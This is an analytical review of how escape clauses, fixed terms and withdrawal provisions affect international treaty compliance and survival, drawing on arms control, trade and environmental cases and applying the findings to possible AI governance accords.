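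Both studies can be right, because one measures whether a state has an anti-dumping law and the other measures how often it uses the procedure. Having the procedure available may reassure a government that rarely uses it. But both studies concern willingness to liberalise, and neither tests whether agreements with escape clauses last longer.

Rosendorff and Milner's best evidence on survival is the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands. Members could negotiate a change in their band, but the conditions grew stricter as monetary union approached. Britain and Italy left in 1992. The model predicts such exits when the conditions for escape become too strict, though one episode cannot rule out other causes.

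### Escape clauses in human rights and arms control

Human rights treaties often allow a government to suspend certain rights during a national emergency. Many lawyers fear that governments will abuse these clauses. Research by Laurence Helfer, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Christopher Fariss on suspensions from 1976 to 2007 found that stable democracies with strong courts and elections used the clauses most often. These democracies generally said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weaker domestic checks usually did not say which rights they were suspending, and kept the suspensions in place for years. Eric Neumayer found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies, but found no such increase in democracies. Escape clauses are therefore a greater threat to compliance in countries where courts and voters cannot hold the government to the clauses'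 conditions.

Arms control treaties often have no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner found none in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty or most of the SALT agreements. They suggest this is because governments face fewer sudden domestic demands over weapons than over trade. Another likely reason is that a temporary suspension can have permanent results. A country that tests a weapon during a suspension keeps what it learned, whereas a country that raises a steel tariff can later cut it back. Koremenos and colleagues, crediting Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, argue that states prefer rigid rules when each side's benefits depend on the other doing exactly what it promised.

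The effect of an escape clause in an AI accord depends on the duty it suspends. A government that suspends a reporting requirement during an emergency can file the missing reports later. If it suspends a limit on training for six months, any model it trains in that time will still exist when the limit returns. An escape clause is a good sign in an accord on incident reports but a warning sign in one that caps AI capabilities, unless the clause also requires the party to lock away or delete what it built.

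### Fixed terms and renegotiation

According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the typical international agreement has an end date. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements in Koremenos's sample have one, compared with just over half of the environmental agreements.

Koremenos argues that states choose fixed terms when they know that cooperation will benefit them but not who will gain most. Suppose two governments expect to share a treaty's gains of 10 units a year equally, but know that economic changes may later shift the split to 8 and 2, in either direction. A permanent treaty could leave one of them with 2 indefinitely. If the treaty lasts ten years, the disadvantaged side can refuse to renew it without better terms, and can do so without breaking any promise.

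The average share is 5 either way, so a government that did not mind risk would have no reason to go through new negotiations. A fixed term makes sense if governments dislike risk, or if they expect the losing side to leave a permanent treaty. The trial period must also reveal who is gaining, which is difficult when many other things affect the results.

Rosendorff and Milner note Koremenos's view that a fixed term can make the initial agreement easier to reach without weakening the incentive to comply. That holds only while the parties expect cooperation to continue. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, a government with a discount factor of 0.6 will comply in a treaty's last year only if it sees at least a 22 percent chance of renewal, assuming that renewal would be permanent and a breach would rule it out. Forecasters should therefore lower their estimates of compliance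 as an end date approaches and renewal talks stall.

Rosendorff and Milner think that reopening a whole agreement is more burdensome than using an escape clause and less likely to succeed. Thompson (2010) suggests in *Rational design in motion* that an escape clause works best when a shock may hit some parties harder than others, since the rules stay intact for everyone else, and that renegotiation works best when new information changes the problem for all parties. AI accords probably face more of the second kind of uncertainty. For example, if new training methods make a limit on computing power obsolete, an escape clause for one country will not fix the limit.

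### How well uncertainty explains flexible terms

In the case studies that Koremenos and colleagues commissioned, uncertainty was associated with flexible terms in all five cases that addressed the link. Three of the four cases on disputes over who gets what also supported the expected link between such disputes and flexible terms. Thompson objects that almost every issue involves some uncertainty and almost every treaty some flexibility, so finding both together proves little. He instead examined what governments said and did in climate change negotiations. He found that uncertainty explained the flexibility of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol quite well, but that bargaining power and arguments over who would bear the costs better explained later changes that loosened the rules.

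*Design in Context* (Copelovitch and Putnam 2014) reanalysed how states choose flexibility provisions and found that earlier agreements between the same parties also influence the choice. Governments that have worked together before know more about each other and have an old text to copy or correct. An end date in a new accord may therefore be weak evidence that the parties are uncertain. If the United States and China signed an AI treaty with a five-year term, a forecaster should check whether their earlier science and technology agreements had similar terms before treating the end date as a sign of uncertainty.

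### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, and wrote this into their identical drafts of August 1967. Italy and West Germany objected because they would be giving up nuclear weapons without knowing whether their alliances would hold, whether inspections would hamper their civil nuclear industries, or whether the nuclear powers would disarm. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for any state that did not give notice.

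The compromise was a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Under the text, the conference could choose only between kinds of extension, so the 25-year mark was more a scheduled decision than a true expiry date.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. At the 1995 conference, some non-nuclear states preferred renewable 25-year periods, which would have preserved their leverage over the nuclear powers. The United States and its allies won majority support for an indefinite extension, and the parties adopted it without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, disarmament principles that included completing a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

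The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits Koremenos's argument well. States that feared being locked into a bad bargain accepted a long trial period, and by its end most of them wanted the treaty to continue. Making it permanent meant that dissatisfied parties could no longer use a renewal vote as leverage. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

### New START

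New START, the successor to the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full five years in early 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty had no escape clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, never resumed. The lack of an escape clause didn't prevent the suspension, but it meant the treaty set no conditions for one and no date for Russia's return.

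New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal deal between the United States and Russia to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

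Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This shared aim does not limit any country's weapons.

### Whether planned expiry is a failure

Koremenos objects to counting planned endings as failures. The objection is strong for a sale of surplus cotton but weaker for New START, because both countries still had the weapons the treaty limited and at least one wanted to keep the limits.

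What happens after the end date is a better guide than the date itself.

| Treaty | End of term | Legal force | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT interim agreement | 1977 | Ended | Both governments said they would keep observing them |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty | 2009 | Ended | New limits and inspections began over a year later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1995 | Extended indefinitely | Continued |
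| New START | 2026 | Ended | No agreed replacement |

Forecasters should distinguish a treaty's legal survival from the survival of its limits. Most forecasting questions ask whether a treaty will be in force on a given date, so an expiry counts as an ending even if it was planned. When judging whether a design works, it is fairer to count an expiry as a failure only if the problem remains and nothing has replaced the treaty's limits. Excluding all planned endings would make New START look like a success.

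A fixed term can lower a treaty's chance of legal survival. Suppose a treaty has a 2 percent chance of ending early in any year. Without an end date, it has about a 78 percent chance of lasting twelve years. With a ten-year term and a 60 percent chance of extension, it has about a 47 percent chance. In 2021, a forecaster could have predicted with more certainty that New START would end by February 2026 unless the parties negotiated something new, because they had already used the only extension the text allowed.

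## Withdrawal terms

Most treaties let a party withdraw without the others' consent, usually after giving notice. A treaty between two states ends when either leaves. A treaty with more parties normally continues for the rest, though a few end if membership falls below a minimum. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties. An AI treaty between only the United States and China would therefore end if either left, while a global one could remain legally in force after both had left.

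### Treaties that say nothing about exit

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rule for treaties that have no terms on termination or withdrawal. A party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

The rule is vague because its drafters disagreed. Helfer (2012) recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission, wanted to list the treaties that states could leave. His list included agreements on trade, alliances and technical cooperation, but not peace treaties, disarmament treaties or treaties that fix a boundary. The final text has no list and refers only to a treaty's nature. An AI treaty with no exit clause could fall into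 either group, since a joint programme of safety research resembles technical cooperation and a cap on training runs resembles disarmament.

North Korea tested the default rule in 1997 by trying to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The committee that monitors the covenant concluded that no party could leave. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, since similar treaties of the period had exit clauses, and that the rights belonged to the people of each country whatever their government did. The UN Secretary-General said North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea sent the committee an overdue report, apparently accepting that it was still bound.

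Other governments have left silent treaties anyway. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies quit the World Health Organization (WHO), and Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) notes that these states came back within a few years, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and often paid part of the dues they had missed. Some lawyers take this as proof that silent treaties forbid exit. Helfer suggests instead that forbidding exit may be a poor way to keep states cooperating. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. It used that right in January 2026 but left dues unpaid, although the reservation required it to settle them.

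### The parts of a withdrawal clause

| Term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Sets the time between announcing withdrawal and being released | One year under the Paris Agreement on climate change |
| Waiting period | Bars any notice for a time after entry into force | Three years under the Paris Agreement |
| Withdrawal window | Allows exit only at set times | If neither party acts in time, the investment treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg union renews for 20 years |
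| Required reasons | Makes the leaving state explain itself | The landmine ban asks for "a full explanation of the reasons" |
| Duties that outlast exit | Keeps some obligations alive after a party leaves | The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years |

Notice periods are most often six or twelve months. The leaving state remains fully bound during that time and can revoke its notice before it takes effect, so notice is strong but not conclusive evidence that a state will leave. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but revoked it in March 2017 after a South African court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports that the Gambia also revoked its notice, while Burundi left the Court. A forecaster should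 check who can authorise or block withdrawal under a country's domestic law as well as what the treaty requires.

Requiring notice can discourage opportunistic exit. We can see this in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier for monitoring, where each government gets 4 a year while both comply. If the treaty allows exit without notice, a government can leave, get 5 before the other side reacts, and get 1 a year from then on. If the treaty requires a year's notice, the government gets 4 in the notice year and 1 a year afterwards, which is always worse than staying. Lawful exit then makes sense only for a government whose payoffs have changed.

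A notice period fails to protect the other parties if the leaving state cheats before it ends, or if they need more time to respond. Three months' notice of withdrawal from a cap on AI training would do little for a government that needed two years to build comparable data centres.

A waiting period instead guards against a government or its successor changing its mind early on. According to Helfer, Koremenos found longer notice periods in treaties with an enforcement problem and longer waiting periods in treaties with a commitment problem, which fits both arguments.

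A duty to give reasons for withdrawing is a weak restraint. Most treaties do not impose one. Arms control treaties often do, but their usual "supreme interests" clause lets the withdrawing state judge whether its reasons are good enough.

Some duties continue after a state leaves a treaty. Even without a special clause, the state remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left, and it is still bound by any treaty rule that is also customary international law. Some treaties go further, such as the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, under which a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict stays bound until peace returns and the release of protected people is complete.

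These terms matter little for a non-binding accord, which a government can leave just by announcing it, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

### Arguments for and against easy exit

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments cannot know how burdensome a treaty will be in ten years, so more of them will join and accept deeper commitments if they can leave when it turns out badly for them. The possibility of leaving also gives members influence. The United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, and returned after both had changed in ways it wanted.

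Weak states may need this influence more, because they are easier to outvote. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, models an organisation in which a powerful group can change policy at the expense of the other members. If the others can leave easily, the powerful group has to limit what it takes from them. In the model, the threat of leaving works even if no one leaves, so an unused withdrawal clause may still affect what the organisation does.

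The main objection to easy exit terms is that states will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Partners who expect this will invest less in carrying out the treaty. Strict exit terms also discourage governments that are not serious from joining. But if circumstances change, strict terms can trap a state that can no longer comply and turn it into a habitual violator.

Easy exit can raise a treaty's compliance rate while reducing its membership. Suppose a treaty has ten members and three no longer want to follow its rules. If they cannot leave, they break the rules as members, and compliance is 70 percent. If they leave, compliance is 100 percent among the remaining seven, even though all ten behave the same way in both cases. A forecaster should check whether a question about compliance counts only current members.

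Other states also cannot respond to a lawful withdrawal as they would to a violation. They can deny the departing state the benefits of membership, but cannot bring it before the treaty's tribunal for conduct after its exit. The departing state loses its vote and its seat on the treaty's committees.

A state that leaves a treaty may also lose some goodwill. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty. He compared how often the treaty's other members and outside states ratified agreements with that state before and after it left. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it, while outside states showed no similar change. Withdrawals from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

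This design rules out explanations that would affect the leaving state's relations with everyone, such as a new government that dislikes treaties in general. It is less able to rule out that a quarrel with the other members caused both the exit and the worse relations afterward. If the estimate is right, leaving does modest damage to a state's relations with the other members, and a government that thinks an AI limit threatens its security would probably accept that damage.

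### How often states leave

Withdrawal is uncommon but not extraordinary. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost at least one member. The share was 14 percent among treaties from the first five years after the war, which have had the longest time to lose members and are more likely to be out of date. Some withdrawals are purely administrative. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one.

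Schmidt counted far fewer exits, with 572 unilateral exits against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010. That is about 0.8 exits per 100 ratifications, compared with 4.8 in the earlier count. The two studies define and collect their cases differently, so forecasters should treat these figures as a range for the base rate. Neither figure is an annual risk, because some ratifications had been in place for decades and others for only a few years.

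In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used hazard models on data from 1815 to 2014 to study whether international organisations survive after members leave. The organisation later died in about one in six cases of withdrawal, but a single member's departure did not raise the risk of death. The risk rose as a larger share of members left. The League of Nations, for example, shrank from 58 members to 23 before it dissolved. When the dominant power in a region left, the organisation was more likely to survive, often because the remaining members made reforms and the dominant power came back.

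That last finding may not apply to AI. An organisation can continue most of its work for a while without its strongest member, but a limit on frontier training would lose much of its purpose if a country with leading developers left. The remaining countries might then have little reason to keep to it.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied why states leave in earlier research covering 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. The main predictors were that a state's preferences diverged from those of other members and that other members had already left. Nationalist governments were not generally more likely to leave. A forecaster can't find these factors in a treaty's text because they concern politics after it is signed.

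### Which treaties have exit clauses

Most quantitative research on exit clauses explains why negotiators choose them. Helfer reports that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found a clause in 60 percent of 142 randomly chosen agreements. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the sample was bilateral, so the overall figure may not describe large multilateral treaties well.

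Daßler and colleagues argue that weak states demand exit clauses as insurance against being outvoted. They tested this argument on organisations founded between the mid-1940s and 2014, expecting the clauses to be more common where no member has a veto.

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 (41%) |
| Majority | 122 | 70 (57%) |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 (77%) |

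The pattern held after Daßler and colleagues controlled for subject, differences in members' power and other features. The predicted chance of an exit clause was about 40 percent under unanimity and almost 70 percent under the other voting rules. The researchers do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since negotiators settle both at the same time. Still, an exit clause in an AI agency with majority voting may show only that smaller members wanted protection, so it would be weak evidence that anyone planned to leave.

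Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded more than 2,500 investment treaties, which protect foreign investors from unfair treatment by the host government. Only 3 percent allowed exit at any time. Another 49 percent allowed it at any time after an initial term, and 35 percent allowed it only during set windows. To measure how long a state was committed, they added the initial term, the notice period and the time for which existing investments stayed protected. The totals ranged from six months to 51 years.

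Democracies that export capital tended to have longer commitments with less democratic partners. Huikuri and Shim argue that these exporters want to bind governments whose courts and legislatures offer investors little protection, but want flexibility for themselves when the partner is already reliable. They found no such pattern among autocratic exporters. They also corrected for seeing clauses only in treaties that states signed, but the correction depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

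Long lock-ins may be most common where one side trusts the other least. If so, a simple comparison could make strict exit terms look harmful, for the same reason that inspections can appear to lower compliance. Exits from investment treaties also cluster by country, and one government's change of policy can end dozens of treaties. India accounted for 75 of the 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021, and Ecuador and Indonesia together accounted for another 46.

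Exit terms may also affect who joins. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements, mainly using signatures from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods, which fits the idea that governments want protection against partners who leave suddenly. However, few agreements had long notice periods. States also favoured types of clause they had accepted before, so some choices may reflect habit.

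| Study | Cases | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Helfer | 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties | Actual exit |
| Schmidt | 222 first exits from multilateral treaties | Actual exit and its effect on later cooperation |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | Withdrawals from international organisations, 1815–2014 | Actual exit and the organisation's survival |
| Koremenos and Nau | 142 agreements | Clause choice |
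| Daßler and colleagues | 264 organisations | Clause choice |
| Huikuri and Shim | More than 2,500 investment treaties | Clause choice |
| Peacock and colleagues | 619 environmental agreements | Signature |

None of these studies tests whether states leave less often when the exit terms are strict. Helfer excluded treaties without an express exit clause from his count, so his data cannot show whether having a clause makes exit more likely. The evidence is better on timing, because exit terms set the earliest date a state's withdrawal can lawfully take effect.

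### The two American exits from the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016. A party must wait three years before giving notice of withdrawal, and then another year before it leaves. President Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal less than seven months after the agreement entered into force, and the second long after the three-year waiting period had ended.

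| Step | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Earliest possible notice | 4 November 2019 | Already possible |
| Notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from announcement to exit | 41 months | 12 months |

The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect the day after Trump lost the presidential election, and his successor, Joe Biden, rejoined after 107 days. The second took effect with three years left in Trump's second term. The same withdrawal clause applied both times, but its waiting period could delay exit only while the agreement was new. Comparing the earliest exit date with the date of the next election helps forecast whether a country will still be a party.

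Huikuri and Shim say that the exit terms essentially muted the effect of the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. That is true of American membership but less true of American conduct, since Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would stop carrying out its emissions target, which was not legally binding. A waiting period can keep a state in a treaty without making it act as the other parties hoped.

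A party could also get around the delay by leaving the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, because under the Paris Agreement a party that leaves the convention leaves the agreement too. The convention's waiting period had expired in the 1990s, so the United States could have been out of both by mid-2018. Trump did not use this route in his first term, but in January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from the convention as well. If an AI protocol sits under a broader convention, a forecaster needs to read the exit terms of both.

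### Exits from the landmine ban

Members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines can withdraw at any time with six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left six months later. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the military threat from Russia. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025.

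These exits came close together, as one would expect from research on international organisations. But the five governments faced the same threat at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each was following the others. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The treaty is still in force, with about 160 member states.

Past compliance gave little warning of withdrawal. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines by 2016, but they left the mine ban when they came to believe they might need the weapon. A limit on military uses of AI would also be hardest to maintain when countries believe they might need what it forbids.

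If a state is in an armed conflict when the treaty's six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. This rule prevented Ukraine from leaving lawfully while Russia's invasion continued. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for, and several parties objected. Like Russia when it suspended New START, Ukraine acted outside the treaty's terms when they did not allow what it wanted. Ukraine remains a party because of the rule, but that is little evidence that it will observe the ban.

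### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must send the notice, with a statement of those events, to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, during a dispute over inspections. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, North Korea ended the suspension and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the original notice remained. Many governments rejected this reasoning. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but has no procedure for pausing one, and if North Korea had to give a new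 three-month notice, it could not have left before 10 April 2003. The treaty's parties have never formally settled North Korea's status. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The three months' notice warned other governments and, in 1993, gave them time to negotiate, but it was far too short to undo what North Korea had built while it was a member. The treaty also has no clause that keeps inspectors in place after a party leaves, and the standard inspection agreement ends when the state's membership does. The Security Council later imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

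If an AI treaty gave members access to advanced chips or shared models in return for accepting limits, a state could collect these benefits, then withdraw and keep them. The treaty could require a withdrawing state to return the chips or keep them under inspection. A longer notice period would give the other parties more time to respond, but the withdrawing state would still have the technology.

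## Studies that test several features together

Treaty clauses tend to appear together. A treaty with inspectors often also has a dispute body and a penalty clause, so a researcher who looks only at inspections may credit them with an effect that the penalties caused. Models that include several features at once can partly separate their effects. The few researchers who have built such models measured different outcomes, ranging from the effects of treaties to the lifespan of organisations.

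### Which treaties have their intended effects

The widest comparison is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which covers only treaties with more than two parties. In a summary for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved. His co-author Mathieu Poirier said in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine, and that they covered 53 treaties.

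Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security had no measurable effect. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour. The studies associated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, with less child labour.

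The review also compared four design features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked equally well with or without it, perhaps because a state can respond to a trade breach with its own tariffs.

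The enforcement finding rests on fewer than 82 studies, because the comparison leaves out trade and finance. It is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Suppose a treaty cuts child labour by 2 percentage points. A study with a standard error of 1 point gives a Z of 2. A study with four times as many observations would typically have a standard error of half a point and give a Z of 4 for the same effect. A high average Z shows that studies detected an effect clearly, but a forecaster cannot convert it into percentage points.

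Results for a single treaty can also change with the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination, notes that findings on human rights treaties have varied by treaty and by type of analysis. It cites work by Simmons that found the children's convention had a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination and none on another routine vaccine, whereas the review portrays the treaty as harmful. The definition of enforcement may matter too. The review's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, but the published category required a specific sanction.

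Selection is another problem, since states may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Poirier and Hoffman still conclude that future treaties outside trade are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That conclusion is too strong, because they concede that researchers have studied some treaties too little to show a benefit, and the lack of a demonstrated benefit is only weak evidence that a treaty failed.

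Treaties from small negotiating forums had larger effects than those from large ones, possibly because getting many governments to agree weakens the text. Estimated effects were also larger when measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may themselves change what governments do. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed in the middle of reforms they had already begun. Von Stein's work on the IMF showed governments lifting restrictions before they accepted the duty to do so.

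### How alliances end

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied which clauses make an alliance likely to end in violation and which make it likely to end in renegotiation. They tracked 304 bilateral alliances, formed between 1816 and 1989, through 2001.

| How the alliance ended | Alliances | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke a major term or abandoned the alliance early | 105 | 8.8 years |
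| The members agreed on different main duties | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| It was still in force, or a new text kept the same main duties | 44 | Not counted |

Alliances that ran their planned course had the shortest lives. This supports Koremenos's complaint that a short agreement need not be an unreliable one.

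Leeds and Savun estimated separate Cox models for violation and renegotiation. In the violation model, an alliance that ends in some other way leaves the sample on that date. The percentages below are calculated from the models' coefficients.

| Feature | Hazard of violation | Hazard of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Promises on non-military issues, such as trade | −62% | +50%, not significant |
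| Formal ratification | −20%, not significant | −60%, weakly significant |
| A stated duration or terms for ending | −3%, not significant | +168% |
| Each step up a three-level scale of peacetime military coordination | +102% | +20%, not significant |
| Each member that is a democracy | −55% | −12%, not significant |
| One major and one minor power | −59% | −46% |

The result for non-military promises is the most useful for treaty design. If 30 percent of alliances without such promises ended in violation within ten years, a 62 percent lower hazard would reduce the share to about 13 percent, ignoring alliances that end in other ways. The proposed reason is that a state that breaks the military promise also risks losing the trade or territorial benefits. An AI treaty that tied limits on training to access to chips would use the same logic.

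Leeds and Savun had expected the opposite result for military coordination, because they thought states would be slow to abandon an alliance after paying for joint commands and bases. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that ambitious plans may collapse when states disagree over how to carry them out, as a plan to merge Syria and Libya did after 1980. Bennett's *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997) had already found no evidence that alliances become more durable as their institutions have more time to develop. In his sample of 207 alliances, older ones were more likely to dissolve.

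Ratification did not clearly reduce violation, which is in some tension with Nyarko's finding that Senate-approved treaties last longer. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval ranging from a 57 percent lower hazard of violation to a 48 percent higher one, so ratification could still have a substantial effect.

Events after signature also had large effects. The hazard of an early ending, by violation or renegotiation, was 88 percent higher once either member's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth, and 53 percent higher after a significant change in either member's political institutions. It was 226 percent higher after a new alliance with an outsider, but Leeds and Savun warn that this figure is probably misleading, because some states look for a new partner when they already want to leave the old one.

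Leeds and Savun acknowledge that selection is again the weakest point. Friendly governments may be more likely to add trade promises, and worried governments may be more likely to insist on joint planning, so the research design cannot separate a clause's effect from the reason for choosing it. The coding rules are a smaller problem. Where the historical record had no information, coders assumed that an alliance with a firm end date had ended on that date, so some alliances that failed quietly may count as fulfilled. The "stated duration" variable also combines end dates with conditions for ending an alliance, so it is an imperfect test of fixed terms.

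### Which ceasefire terms go with lasting peace

Compliance and survival are hard to tell apart for a ceasefire, because renewed war both breaks the agreement and ends it. Fortna (2003) used hazard models in *Scraps of Paper?* to study how long peace lasted after wars between states.

A ceasefire's terms might only reflect how likely the war was to restart anyway, so Fortna's models control for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, including how decisive the victory was. Her later book also considers the two sides' history of conflict and asks whether states adopt strong ceasefires in the hardest cases or the easiest. Any remaining selection effect would make the terms look less useful than they are if states adopt them in the hardest cases, and more useful if they adopt them in the easiest.

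With these controls, *Scraps of Paper?* finds that demilitarised zones, guarantees by outside states, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affect how long peace lasts. A demilitarised zone keeps the armies apart, so a surprise attack takes longer to mount and patrols are less likely to run into each other by accident. A joint commission lets officers raise a shooting incident with the other side before their governments respond to it.

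Wars between states are rare, so the evidence comes from few cases. Governments that accept peacekeepers may also be more tired of fighting than the controls can capture. Still, this is some of the better evidence that terms matter, because Fortna took the difficulty of each case into account. Her result also resembles Mitchell's on oil tankers, because a buffer zone limits what an army can do just as a separate ballast tank limits what a captain can do.

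### Which international organisations last

Many treaties create an organisation, and the end of an organisation is easier to date than the gradual weakening of a commitment. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. A later count based on her work found that 218 of 561 had died, or 39 percent. She recorded each organisation's function, membership and geographic reach, and found that those with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that one member's exit rarely ends an organisation.

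Large memberships may therefore help treaties survive but make them less effective, since Poirier and Hoffman found weaker effects for treaties from large forums. A global AI agency might last longer than a pact among five governments but achieve less.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020) tested design more directly in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. They drew a stratified random sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, and distinguished those that died from those that were replaced by a successor or absorbed into another body. For example, the African Union replaced the Organisation of African Unity, but the Warsaw Pact had no successor.

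They found no effect of treaty flexibility on survival, although they had expected flexible organisations to cope better with shocks. They counted escape and withdrawal clauses, loosely worded mandates, provisions for amendment or expiry, and majority voting as forms of flexibility. The size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of death, and organisations with larger staffs tended to last longer. Less institutionalised organisations, and those whose members wanted different things, were more likely to be replaced.

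A large staff can help an organisation survive by lobbying for it and finding it new work. But the causation could easily run the other way, since governments hire more people for organisations they value and stop filling posts in those they intend to close. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge the general problem that major powers invest in the bodies they want to keep, and they claim only an association. The null result on flexibility also deserves some caution, because a modest benefit would be hard to detect with 150 organisations and several kinds of ending, and the benefit of a withdrawal clause in some organisations may be offset by the harm of a loose mandate in others.

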